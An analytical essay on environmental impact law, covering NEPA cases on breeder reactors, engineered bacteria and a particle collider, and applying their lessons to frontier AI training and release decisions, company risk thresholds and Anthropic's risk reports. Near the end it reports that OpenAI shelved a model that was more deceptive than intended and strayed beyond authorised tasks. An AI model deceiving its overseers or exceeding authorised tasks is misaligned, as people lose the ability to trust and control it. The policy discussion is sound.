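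The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that lower courts had turned a procedural law into a substantive one that was often fatal to federal projects. The appeals court results for 2024 don't fit that description well, at least for the most recent period. But a count of verdicts would leave out any project that a developer abandoned for fear of years in court, even if the project would eventually have won.

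The Institute for Progress, another think tank that supports reform, refers to an "invisible graveyard" of projects and acknowledges that these effects are hard to quantify. By contrast, an analysis from the Environmental Law Institute concludes that reviews and permits rarely delay or block large renewable energy projects.

Zapatka and Landau found that 91 percent of roughly 32,000 energy reviews were categorical exclusions, the quickest kind of review. Defenders of NEPA can cite this as evidence that the law seldom demands much. Reformers can answer that the remaining 9 percent include the largest projects, and that a single power line may matter more than hundreds of minor repairs.

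The figures for solar and wind power are just as ambiguous. Resources for the Future estimates that projects that went through NEPA assessments supplied about 10 percent of the growth in large-scale solar capacity from 2010 to 2023, and 3.7 percent of the growth in wind. With shares this small, NEPA probably doesn't explain most delays in renewable energy. But the shares would also be small if developers avoided federal land to escape the review. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to estimate what developers would have built without NEPA.

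Xuereb objects that faster approval may only move the harms of development onto other people. Before NEPA, federal officials let Union Oil drill off Santa Barbara with 239 feet of protective steel casing in its well, although the rules required 300. The well blew out in January 1969 and released more than three million gallons of oil. Residents had opposed the drilling, but the government approved the platform's construction permits without a public hearing. NEPA would have let residents make officials examine the danger, but it would not have required officials to refuse the well. Enforcing the existing casing rule might have done more to prevent the spill.

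Better records would settle some of this dispute. Zapatka and Landau recommend common standards for the data that agencies keep on their reviews. If each agency also recorded which alternative it chose, and whether the sponsor withdrew first, researchers could count how many assessed projects were dropped.

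## Has environmental assessment been applied to a new technology before it was in use?

American judges have twice told federal agencies to study a technology more thoroughly before it was in use. In 1973 the technology was a new kind of nuclear reactor, and in 1985 it was genetically engineered bacteria. In 2008 another judge dismissed a lawsuit that demanded an assessment of whether a particle collider might destroy the Earth, but did not rule on the danger.

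### A reactor still in development

Nuclear engineers hoped the fast breeder reactor would prevent a fuel shortage. Ordinary reactors run mainly on uranium-235, which is rare. A breeder surrounds its core with uranium-238, which is far more common, and neutrons from the core turn some of it into plutonium that other reactors can use. In about ten years, a typical breeder would make enough fuel for itself and a second reactor of similar size.

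The Atomic Energy Commission had made one type of breeder its priority, and President Nixon promised a successful demonstration by 1980. Federal spending on the programme rose from about $90 million in the 1971 fiscal year to $130 million in 1972, and the Commission expected to spend over $2 billion more. It predicted that by 2000 breeders would have as much capacity as all the power stations already operating in the United States.

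The Commission accepted that each test facility and demonstration plant needed its own EIS. The Scientists' Institute for Public Information, a campaigning group, sued for an EIS on the whole programme. The Commission replied that it would have to look into a crystal ball to write one, and a district judge agreed that the programme did not need an EIS yet.

The federal appeals court in Washington reversed that decision in June 1973. In *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission*, Wright (1973) reasoned that developing a technology affects the environment because nobody can build the plants without it. As in the Calvert Cliffs case two years earlier, he worried that money already spent would become a reason to go ahead. Spending on one technology also holds back others, and the Commission admitted that its programme had slowed work on other breeder designs.

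Wright found the timing harder to decide. A study at the start of the research would be guesswork, but if the study waited until the technology was finished, it would be accurate but useless because the important choices would already have been made. "NEPA requires predictions, but not prophecy," he wrote. He asked four questions to decide when a study should be done.

| Question | Answer for the breeder in 1973 |
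|---|---|
| How likely is the technology to succeed commercially, and how soon? | Likely, and within about ten years |
| How much can assessors already know about its effects and about the alternatives? | A good deal, because the Commission had estimated the waste from each plant and the number of plants |
| How far is the programme committing resources and closing off options? | Over $100 million a year, with slower work on rival designs |
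| How severe would the effects be? | Very severe, with about 600,000 cubic feet of highly radioactive waste by 2000 |

This was the kind of waste that the government later planned to bury at Yucca Mountain.

Wright was not persuaded by the remark about the crystal ball, because the Commission had already forecast the breeder's costs and benefits beyond 2000 to win funding from Congress. Those forecasts did not quantify environmental harm, but he thought that their use in securing funding showed similar forecasts were good enough for an EIS. He told agencies with long research programmes to review regularly, perhaps every year, whether it was time to prepare one, and to give written reasons if they decided to wait.

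Earlier NEPA lawsuits had mostly concerned individual projects. The Environmental Law Reporter's commentary *Application of NEPA to Long-Range Technology Development Programs* (1973) called the decision a landmark because it applied the Act to the earliest phases of a programme.

The government completed the EIS in 1975 and continued the programme. President Carter tried to cancel the demonstration plant, at Clinch River in Tennessee, in 1977, and Congress stopped paying for it in 1983. The plant's cost had risen steeply, uranium had turned out to be plentiful, and Americans were using much less electricity than planners had expected. Critics also feared that the plutonium would end up in weapons. It is unclear whether the EIS contributed to the cancellation.

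The United States had no commercial breeders in 2000, so Wright's answer to his own first question was wrong. The study was still worth requiring, because the case for the breeder rested on forecasts of electricity demand, and a serious comparison with not developing it would have required testing those forecasts.

Wright's questions carry less legal weight today. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club*, the Supreme Court held that judges may not use factors they devised themselves to require a study before an agency has made a proposal. In 1979 the Court ruled that a budget request is not a proposal for legislation, which removed one of his arguments. The Council on Environmental Quality adopted his main idea in its 1978 regulations, which required a study of a new technology before investment in it was likely to restrict later alternatives. The Council repealed all of these regulations in 2025.

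### Bacteria that prevent frost

Some bacteria that live on leaves make a protein on which ice crystals form. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, of the University of California at Berkeley, altered the bacteria so that they no longer triggered frost. The two planned to spray the altered strain on potatoes, tomatoes and beans, hoping it would displace the natural one.

The scientists needed permission from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, because it funded genetic research at their university. The NIH had banned outdoor releases of engineered organisms in 1976, but since 1978 its director could make exceptions. Its advisory committee first supported the experiment 7–5, with two abstentions, and the director postponed a decision. After the scientists reduced the number of sites from six to one, the committee voted 19–0 in favour, and the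 director approved the experiment in June 1983.

Three environmental groups and two individuals, including the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued. A district judge halted the experiment in May 1984, about a week before it was due to begin, and the appeals court upheld that part of his order the next year.

Wright (1985), in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*, found that the NIH's records contained one sentence on whether the bacteria might spread, which an evaluator had copied almost word for word from the scientists' application. According to that sentence, insects or wind might carry a very small number of bacteria away from the site, and natural processes would limit their survival. Nobody had considered what any surviving bacteria might do.

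This was a serious omission because bacteria multiply, so a small number could matter as much as a large one. The university pointed out that bacteria that did not trigger frost already existed in nature, and that mutants produced with chemicals had done no harm. But the scientists had recommended their strain as more stable and competitive than the chemical mutants, and those qualities could also help it spread. The university conceded that the natural bacteria were probably weaker than the new strain too.

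Wright told the NIH to assess the risk properly and then decide whether the experiment needed a full EIS. He lifted the district judge's ban on approving other releases, but said the agency must at least consider a single study covering all of them.

Judge George MacKinnon agreed with the result but not with much of the criticism. He understood why specialists had unanimously approved releasing an organism so similar to those already living in the fields. He complained that the plaintiffs had ignored the NIH's invitation to comment, and he warned that such delays could cripple a promising science.

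In November 1985 the EPA (1985), the federal environmental regulator, approved small field tests of similar bacteria by the company Advanced Genetic Sciences. A district court upheld the approval the following March, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). The company and the Berkeley scientists both sprayed their bacteria in April 1987, with no known harm. The Berkeley experiment started almost three years late, though the lawsuit explains only part of the delay.

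The specialists were apparently right, but Wright's ruling was still reasonable, because the sentence in the NIH's records would have been the same if the specialists had been wrong.

### A collider and the end of the world

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, built the Large Hadron Collider to collide protons at higher energies than any earlier machine. Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, two residents of Hawaii, feared that it might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth, or either of two kinds of exotic particle that might set off a runaway reaction. A CERN safety group had found no basis for concern, partly because cosmic rays have been striking planets and stars at even higher energies for billions of years.

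Sancho and Wagner sued in March 2008, arguing that the United States had helped pay for the collider and so had to write an EIS. The district court ruled in late September, after CERN had switched the machine on. *Can NEPA save the world?* (2009), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, reports that the collider ran for nine days before breaking down.

NEPA applies only to "major Federal actions". In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy*, Gillmor (2008) considered whether the collider was one by looking at how much the government had paid and how much control it had. The government had contributed $531 million to construction, about 9 percent of the total, and earlier courts had found 10 percent too little. It could attend meetings of CERN's council but not vote. Gillmor concluded that the collider was not a major federal action, so she had no jurisdiction over the case. She acknowledged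 that scientists disagreed about the collider but said that Congress had not passed NEPA to let them debate the matter in federal court.

The Ninth Circuit appeals court dismissed the case for different reasons in *Sancho v. US Department of Energy* (2010). It held that Wagner could not sue because he had shown only a speculative fear, not a credible threat of harm. A ruling against the American agencies would not have helped him anyway, because CERN was not a party to the case and would have kept the collider running.

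Courts require a credible threat, which creates a difficulty for anyone worried about a new technology, because an assessment is partly meant to find out whether the threat is credible. Without this requirement, though, anybody could demand a study of any disaster they could imagine. The Large Hadron Collider restarted in November 2009, and physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012.

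### How a judge might weigh such a claim

In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) considered what a judge could have done if the lawsuit over the collider had reached the question of risk. He thought disaster very unlikely and took no position on whether the collider should run. He wanted judges to be able to handle such cases because others might follow, including some about artificial intelligence.

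American judges have sometimes stopped dangerous activities even when an accident was unlikely. In 1946 an appeals court sided with a railway that wanted to stop a coal company from undermining the mountainside above its track. A landslide was unlikely to hit a passing train, but the court would not "gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

Johnson argues that the usual legal tools fail when the alleged harm is the end of the world. A judge asked for an emergency order compares the hardship on each side and asks whether the case raises serious questions. The end of the world outweighs any hardship to CERN, so the ruling depends on whether the questions are serious, and a judge cannot check the physics. Expert witnesses would not settle the matter, because most people who understand the subject have careers that depend on particle colliders, and the lawsuit alleges that the scientific community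 itself has misjudged the risk.

Cost-benefit analysis looks more objective, but Johnson shows how easily the answer changes. He takes an example from Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar who had studied an earlier collider on Long Island. Posner subtracted the collider's cost, and the probability of disaster multiplied by the loss, from the value of the research:

$2.1 billion − $1.7 billion − (1 in 1 million × $500 trillion) = −$100 million

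On these figures, the collider was not worth running. But Posner admitted that his research value was arbitrary, and he had valued each human life at only $50,000. Johnson raised the research value to $3 billion and lowered the value of a life to $35,000, which reduced the potential loss to about $180 trillion and turned the result into a gain of $1.1 billion. When he then counted everybody who might live in the next five billion years, the potential loss rose to $3.87 trillion trillion. Even a one-in-a-million chance of that loss would outweigh any conceivable benefit from physics.

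Johnson therefore suggests that judges examine the people and methods behind a safety claim. They would ask whether the underlying theory is new or unstable, whether the calculations might contain mistakes, whether group loyalty discourages doubt, and whether the assessors have a stake in the answer.

He had some evidence that these problems were real. In a safety study of the Long Island collider, four physicists calculated that, under one set of assumptions, the chance of catastrophe was below 1 in 5,000, and they called this a comfortable margin. After the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent criticised their reasoning, they revised the limit to 1 in 50,000 and stopped giving an opinion on what risk was acceptable. Three of the four planned to do experiments at the collider. Everyone who wrote the two main papers on black holes at CERN had a connection with the laboratory.

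An assessor with a conflict of interest can still be right, and in a small field almost everyone who understands the question will have one. Johnson's questions could count against nearly any advanced research, so they are a weak basis for shutting down a machine. They better justify ordering an independent study, which costs far less than a mistaken shutdown.

### The worst-case rule

The Council on Environmental Quality had tried to make agencies study unlikely disasters. Under its 1978 regulations, an agency that lacked important information, and could not get it at an affordable cost, had to describe the worst that might happen and indicate how likely it was. Nicholas Yost, who had led the drafting of the regulations, defended the rule in the Environmental Law Reporter (1983) when the Council proposed to weaken it. He quoted the Council's own 1981 guidance, which asked for analysis of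 unlikely events with catastrophic impacts.

The worst-case analysis rule worked reasonably well when assessors knew what kind of accident to expect. The first appeals court to interpret it considered a deepwater port at Galveston, Texas, where a supertanker might spill its oil into a large estuary. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *CEQ's "Worst Case Analysis" Rule for EISs*, the court held that the rule covered such a spill. Critics complained that with less familiar dangers, an assessor could always imagine something worse.

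The Council on Environmental Quality (1986) replaced the rule in May 1986. Agencies still had to evaluate improbable catastrophes, but only if the analysis was supported by "credible scientific evidence" and not based on "pure conjecture". When information was missing, they had to say so and obtain it unless the cost was exorbitant. If they could not obtain it, they had to summarise the existing evidence and evaluate the harm using generally accepted methods.

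The new test would still have covered the oil spill, because tankers do run aground. It mattered more for new technologies, which have no record of accidents. Microscopic black holes show how hard it is to separate credible risks from conjecture. Under some respectable theories, the collider could produce them, but physicists expected them to vanish almost instantly. A study might therefore classify their creation as credible and their survival, which is what would make them dangerous, as conjecture.

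The appeals court for the western states kept requiring worst-case analysis after 1986, reasoning that the duty came from older court decisions. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this in May 1989 with *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, the case about the ski resort and the mule deer. The justices accepted the Council on Environmental Quality's view that the old rule drew too much attention to speculative harms. Five weeks before the ruling, the Exxon Valdez had spilled more than ten million gallons of oil in Alaska. An article on the ruling, *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation*, calls the timing ironic.

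The Council rescinded the 1986 provision in 2025, along with its other regulations. NEPA itself requires agencies to cover "reasonably foreseeable" effects, but without the provision it is less clear whether these include an improbable catastrophe.

In 2023 Congress also limited the research an agency must do when deciding whether a proposal needs a full EIS. The agency can rely on existing data, and has to do new scientific research only if it is essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives and would not take an unreasonable amount of time or money. This is sensible for a road, since engineers have built thousands of them. But there may be little existing data on a new technology, and an agency could dismiss a danger for lack of evidence when nobody has looked for any. The exception for essential research should prevent this, but the agency itself initially decides what is essential.

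### When to assess a training run

A private company's training run is not usually a federal action, but Wright's four questions can still help identify when an assessment would be useful.

The answer to his question about success favours an early assessment. A company that starts training a frontier model usually expects a working product within months, while the breeder was ten years away. The company spends a great deal of money on that expectation, although the run may disappoint.

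Severity is harder to judge because it depends on what the model turns out to be able to do. A model that writes slightly better emails would do little harm, but one that taught a novice to make a biological weapon could contribute to many deaths. Following the 1986 rule, an assessor could decide which dangers to study by looking for credible evidence, such as an earlier model that could already perform some of the steps in making such a weapon, without waiting for an attack.

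The other two questions, about information and closed options, lead to conflicting answers about when to assess a model. Before training, a company can test its existing models and train small versions of the new one. It can predict fairly well how the model's average error will fall as it uses more computing power, but it is much worse at predicting when a particular ability will become dangerous. The best evidence comes from testing the finished model, after the company has paid for training and the weights exist.

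| Time of the assessment | Best evidence | What refusing can still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Tests of earlier models and small trial runs | Saves the whole cost and prevents the model from existing |
| During training | Tests of partly trained versions | Saves the remaining cost and prevents further gains in ability |
| After training | Tests of the finished model | Prevents use and release, but not theft |
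| After the company publishes the weights | Experience of real use | Very little, because others have copies |

As with the half-finished bypass, money already spent can change the right decision. Suppose that training a model costs $500 million, that its benefits are worth $800 million, and that the expected harm to other people is $400 million. Before training, the costs and harm exceed the benefits by $100 million, so the company should not begin. After training, the $500 million cannot be recovered, and releasing the model produces a net gain of $400 million. Even an honest assessor who started work just before release would therefore approve the model, although the company should not have trained it.

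The possibility of theft is another reason to start assessment early. In its 1976 EIS on genetic engineering, the NIH warned that ending the experiments would not stop the spread of a dangerous organism that had already escaped. Similarly, a company that deletes its own copy of a model does not remove a stolen copy. Assessors can study the risk of theft in advance. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Tri-Valley CAREs v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2012) describes a dispute over a California laboratory for dangerous microbes. The Department of Energy had considered whether a terrorist, including one on the staff, might steal and release a pathogen, and an appeals court found its assessment adequate.

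A single assessment cannot be both early and well informed, so a company would need to revise it. Wright expected the Commission to amend its EIS as it learned more. An AI company could write a first draft before training, update it after testing the partly trained model, and complete it when the training run ends. Wright suggested an annual review, which would be too slow for companies that replace their models every few months. Tests during training could also be falsely reassuring, because companies usually add further training at the end that makes a model much more capable.

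Wright thought that one purpose of an EIS was to show what nobody yet knew, so the first version could be useful even if it contained little but guesses. A company could fairly object to a detailed forecast of accidents as guesswork. But Wright's reply to the Atomic Energy Commission also applies here. A company that tells investors what its next model will be able to do has already made a forecast, and can use it to consider what harm those abilities might cause.

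## Do AI assessments already ask whether to train or release at all?

Governments that want to use AI for a particular task often have to explain why they could not manage without it. Developers of frontier models mostly ask whether a model's risk is low enough, and rarely have to explain why they should build or release it at all. Anthropic also promises to weigh its models' risks against their benefits, but the first such comparison it published was between staying a leading AI company and no longer being one, and did not describe a future without a particular model.

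### What NEPA covers

Private training is not a federal action, so NEPA applies to AI only through physical things that need federal approval, such as land, power lines and buildings. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* describes the largest data centres as warehouse-like buildings with thousands of servers, and projects that the industry's growth will require substantial new power generation.

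The federal government also owns land that data centre developers want. In its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands*, the Department of Energy said it was exploring how its land could help meet this demand. Mondaq's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-Located Power* lists the invitations for proposals that followed in September and October 2025 for sites in Idaho, Tennessee, South Carolina and Kentucky.

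Leasing such a site is a federal decision. In an assessment of the lease, "no action" would mean that the land stays as it is, without the construction traffic, the noise or the extra demand for water and electricity. The company could still train the model on computers elsewhere. The government can also move its plans to another site. Hellbender Press' *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the department had stopped accepting proposals for its Tennessee site and was concentrating on Ohio and Kentucky.

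Some federal reviews of data centre projects do not consider alternatives. In May 2026, the Department of Energy's National Energy Technology Laboratory completed a *Categorical Exclusion (CX) Determination Form* (2026) for a project called Data Center Flex. The form's categories include solar panels and short pipelines, and if a project fits one of them, officials do not have to compare it with any alternative, including no action.

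Even a full EIS for a data centre would probably not cover what its models might do. Under *Seven County*, an agency may leave out the effects of projects that are separate in time or place. A model that somebody misuses abroad, years after its training, is further removed from the data centre than Utah's oil wells were from the railway in that case.

### AI for particular tasks

The idea of assessing AI systems came partly from environmental law. In 2017 the law professor Andrew Selbst proposed that police forces write "algorithmic impact statements", modelled on the impact statements that NEPA requires, before they adopted software to predict crime. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, set out a broader scheme in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018). A public agency would assess a system before buying it, publish the results and invite comments. People could challenge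 an inadequate assessment.

In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), Selbst argued that assessments could make developers consider harm while they could still change the design, and could give regulators information they lacked. But he expected companies to turn the assessments into paperwork for avoiding liability. A no-action alternative would be especially prone to this, because a company's lawyers have little reason to record a good argument for cancelling its product.

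Governments and international bodies have since written many such tools. UNESCO published its Ethical Impact Assessment in 2023. Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they automate administrative decisions. Researchers at Utrecht University wrote a fundamental rights assessment for the Dutch government in 2021, and the EU later created its own in Article 27 of the AI Act. The US standards agency, NIST, published a voluntary risk management framework in 2023.

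| Tool | What it asks about doing without AI |
|---|---|
| UNESCO | Whether the team considered options without an algorithm, and why it prefers AI |
| Canada | Whether officials considered a process without automation, and what would happen if they did not deploy the system |
| Netherlands | Whether a less intrusive method could achieve the same goal |
| EU, Article 27 | Nothing specific; the list covers the system's purpose, the people affected, the likely harm and human oversight |
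| NIST | Whether there are "viable non-AI alternative systems, approaches, or methods" |

Canada's question about not deploying the system comes closest to a no-action alternative. It also invites the same one-sided answer as the 2023 amendment to NEPA. A department can list slower service and higher costs as the consequences of not deploying, and leave out that its staff would keep making decisions they can explain. The department's answers to the questionnaire are scored, and the score determines the safeguards and how senior the approving official must be.

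A March 2024 White House memorandum was more direct, instructing American federal agencies not to use AI that affected people's rights or safety if its benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks. Its April 2025 replacement requires agencies to record the purpose and expected benefit of each "high-impact" use, and to stop any use that does not meet the memorandum's minimum safeguards.

These questions are relatively easy to answer for a particular use, because there is usually an existing process to compare it with. An office that wants software to sort benefit claims can measure how long its staff take and how often they are wrong. Those measurements are a reasonable baseline, though the staff's performance may change if the number of claims grows.

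There is little evidence of how often AI assessments lead to a decision not to use AI. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) found 61 automated systems that governments in several countries had cancelled or paused. The reasons included lawsuits, public opposition and doubts about whether the systems worked. The study did not count the systems that impact assessments had stopped, and an official who drops an idea halfway through the questionnaire may leave no public record.

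### Thresholds for frontier models

Most frontier AI assessments use a threshold test. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the AI Act, signatories promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control. Each company sets its own criteria in advance. If a model fails them, the company must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it, and then assess it again.

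Signatories also have to send the EU's AI Office their reasons for proceeding. This resembles a record of decision, but the reasons concern whether the risk is acceptable. A company doesn't have to explain why releasing the model is better than waiting or keeping an older model in service.

Company frameworks follow the same pattern. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and during development too if the capability is "Critical". Google DeepMind has its own list of critical capability levels. In its release document for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as low because the model was still well below the ability of the company's human researchers, and it kept the previous model's biological safeguards.

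Some thresholds do contain a limited comparison with a world without the model. In its February 2025 framework, Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which depends on what criminals could do without it. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with biological weapons to the help available from the tools of 2021. Anthropic asks whether a well-funded team could use a model in place of rare experts whom it would have to recruit if the best AI models were still those of 2023.

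Comparing against a fixed year, 2023, shows the total increase in harm since then, even if each step was small. But these comparisons don't cover how much good the model would do, or whether people could get most of that good from an existing model.

A threshold test can therefore approve a low-risk model that hardly improves on the last one, or reject a model whose benefits would easily justify a risk slightly above the threshold. But a company can write the rule before it knows which model will fail the test, and it does not have to forecast the world without the model. In principle, this makes a threshold harder to dispute than a broad judgement about harms and benefits.

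Companies can change their thresholds. Anthropic revised its definition of automated AI research in April and July 2026, and its definition of novel biological and chemical weapons in May. It said the April change clarified the definition and the May change made the definition fit the danger better. In a commentary on *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects any leading company to change or ignore a threshold if crossing it seems harmless. He also expects companies to act cautiously when a model seems dangerous but has not technically crossed a threshold.

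State laws mostly require companies to publish their own rules and follow them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how they review those assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law does not require them to describe what would happen if they did neither.

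New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, which would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". "Unreasonable" could have led judges to compare risks with benefits, as they often do in negligence cases. The governor then negotiated a version closer to California's law. New York's version takes effect in January 2027.

### Anthropic's weighing of risks and benefits

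Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) combines thresholds with a promise to consider benefits. Until February 2026, the company promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It no longer makes this promise unconditionally because it thinks a pause by one company could make the world less safe if less careful rivals continued.

Under version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since July 8, 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must explain whether Anthropic believes the risks it has identified "are justified by corresponding benefits", and if so, why. According to the introduction, this covers both training and deploying models, and the benefits meant are those to the world. Anthropic's profits should therefore not count, just as a developer's profits do not count under EU habitats law.

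The closest environmental equivalent is California's statement of overriding considerations, but a California agency must first deal with any feasible alternative that would do substantially less damage. Anthropic's list of contents for a Risk Report covers threats, test results, safeguards and plans, but not other options or the expected future without the model.

Alternatives matter because a model's benefits can outweigh its risks even when a safer option would be better. Suppose releasing a model to everyone would produce $10 billion in benefits and $4 billion in expected harm. Releasing it only to hospitals and universities would produce $8 billion in benefits and $500 million in expected harm. The general release passes the test with a net gain of $6 billion, but the restricted release has a net gain of $7.5 billion.

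The policy comes closest to a comparison in one case. If Anthropic finds that the industry's overall risk is high, and defends its own decision partly by arguing that its systems add little to that risk, it must also discuss "the benefits, if any" of keeping its existing models and of advancing the frontier. These options resemble continuing to manage a forest under its old plan and adopting a new one. If the argument about adding little risk plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to protect the company's public purpose, must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide, then inform the board and the trust.

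Risk Reports are less suitable for deciding whether to train a model, because Anthropic publishes them on a schedule, not before each training run or release. Anthropic writes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, but the policy doesn't require it to weigh risks and benefits in either case. If Anthropic starts using an important model internally between two Risk Reports, it reviews that decision after the fact, in the next report.

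The policy requires delay in only two situations, both involving a model that could automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is ahead of everyone else, it must delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can already make such an argument, it must delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances.

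### What the Risk Reports compare

Anthropic published its first *Risk Report* under the new policy in February 2026. The report concentrates on Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time, and rates the risk in each of four areas as low or very low. It discusses benefits in about five pages near the end and weighs them against the risks in one short paragraph. Because the risks are low, Anthropic concludes that its work to date passes "a societal cost-benefit test, by keeping our company in position" to do useful things.

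Anthropic says that being a frontier company lets it offer charities discounts of 70 to 75 percent, develop safety methods that other companies can copy, and advise governments about what the newest models can do. It also reports that more than 10,000 scientists had used its research tools in the previous 28 days. If it were no longer a frontier company, it writes, it would lose "a hard-won, hard-to-replicate opportunity" to work for the public benefit.

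This describes a future in which Anthropic is not at the frontier. It leaves out what would have happened if the company had gone without Claude Opus 4.6 and kept Claude Opus 4.5 in service for another six months.

Combining all of a company's activities in this way can hide a bad decision. Suppose a company's activities bring the public $100 billion in benefits and $20 billion in expected harm. Its latest model accounts for $2 billion of the benefits and $5 billion of the harm. The company passes easily, although the public would be $3 billion better off if the company had withheld that model.

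Anthropic could reply that it can't consider each model's benefits separately. A company that skips too many models will eventually fall behind and lose the benefits of being at the frontier, so part of the $100 billion depends on each new model. This is fair, but it doesn't show that any particular model is necessary. A company with a lead of several months could probably skip or postpone one release and remain at the frontier.

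The February report contains some of what a better comparison would need. For each danger, Anthropic considers how much risk its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, which is roughly the harm that would disappear without Anthropic's systems. Anthropic also considers how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices.

Anthropic also admits that its success may speed up AI development elsewhere, because rivals copy its methods and investors see that AI makes money. It lists arguments that this makes the world more dangerous, such as by leaving less time for safety research and regulation, and arguments that it makes the world safer, such as by preserving democracies' lead over authoritarian governments. Anthropic reaches no conclusion and calls the subject a caveat to its findings of low risk. An environmental assessment would list the extra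 time for research as a benefit of the no-action alternative.

In one place, Anthropic does discuss a mitigated alternative, which was to extend its strictest filters to more of the biology that might help somebody design a new pathogen. It had not done so because the filters might also block useful medical research, and it wasn't sure that any way of making the risk very low would do society more good than harm. A comparison of alternatives requires this kind of reasoning, though Anthropic did not estimate how much research would be lost or how much risk avoided.

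The conclusion depends heavily on the finding that risks are low, and outsiders have questioned parts of that finding. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research. It did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low, and it found significant problems with the rigour of the analysis.

Anthropic later corrected the report after discovering that its filters against biological weapons had been off for a group of contractors who rated the model's answers. According to Mowshowitz, this lasted almost a year and involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk in February from very low to low. Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have increased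 real-world risk, but said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about. The new rating would not necessarily alter the weighing, but Anthropic had published no figures that would let a reader check.

The August report is much longer and adds a section on how Anthropic reviews models before using them internally. Mowshowitz says the argument about benefits is much the same as before. Anthropic lists the good it has done, including its careful handling of a dangerous model and its support for state safety laws, and concludes that its continued development passes a cost-benefit test. "They would think that," he writes, adding that the company obviously cannot be objective. He sees some merit in both sides.

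METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, is more favourable than its earlier review. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both reviews covered automated research and did not assess whether the benefits of Anthropic's work justified the risks.

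### Decisions to hold back in 2026

Companies did decide several times in 2026 not to proceed, or not to proceed yet.

| Month | Decision | Reported reason | Kind of option |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners | Its ability to attack computer systems | Restricted release |
| August | Anthropic reports no plans to release "Model 2" | Unclear | Internal use only |
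| August | OpenAI slows the release of Astra | It could not rule out critical hacking ability | Postponed release |
| September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | It fell short in alignment tests | No release |
| November | Anthropic delays training its next model | More time to improve security | Postponed training |

When public accounts of these decisions give a reason, it is a danger or a failed standard. The accounts do not compare the options side by side, as an EIS would.

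Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its test results, reports a "striking leap" over earlier models on many tests. *Overview*, an independent summary of the card, reports that the model succeeded in 84 percent of attempts to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with 15.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave the model to vetted organisations that could use it to strengthen their defences, and did not offer it to the general public.

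The *Responsible Scaling Policy* did not require this restriction. It sets no threshold for hacking, and Anthropic had rated the risk of the model acting harmfully on its own as very low, though higher than for earlier models. A company that relied only on its formal threshold test could have released the model to everybody. Anthropic evidently considered another option and chose it, keeping part of the benefit while avoiding much of the danger.

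A company can keep using a model that it does not release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were using Model 2 heavily for programming and for producing data. Mowshowitz reports that it scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well models could replace the company's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. He suggested that Anthropic might have kept it back because it was specialised, because it was dangerous, or to avoid helping rivals. If the main danger is that AI speeds up AI development, using the model only inside the company does little to avoid that danger.

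OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra was more conventional. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), quoted OpenAI's safety chief as saying that the model did not meet the company's standards. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive than OpenAI wanted and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the refusal was brief in practice, like the Forest Service's refusals when it lost an appeal and had to prepare a new assessment.

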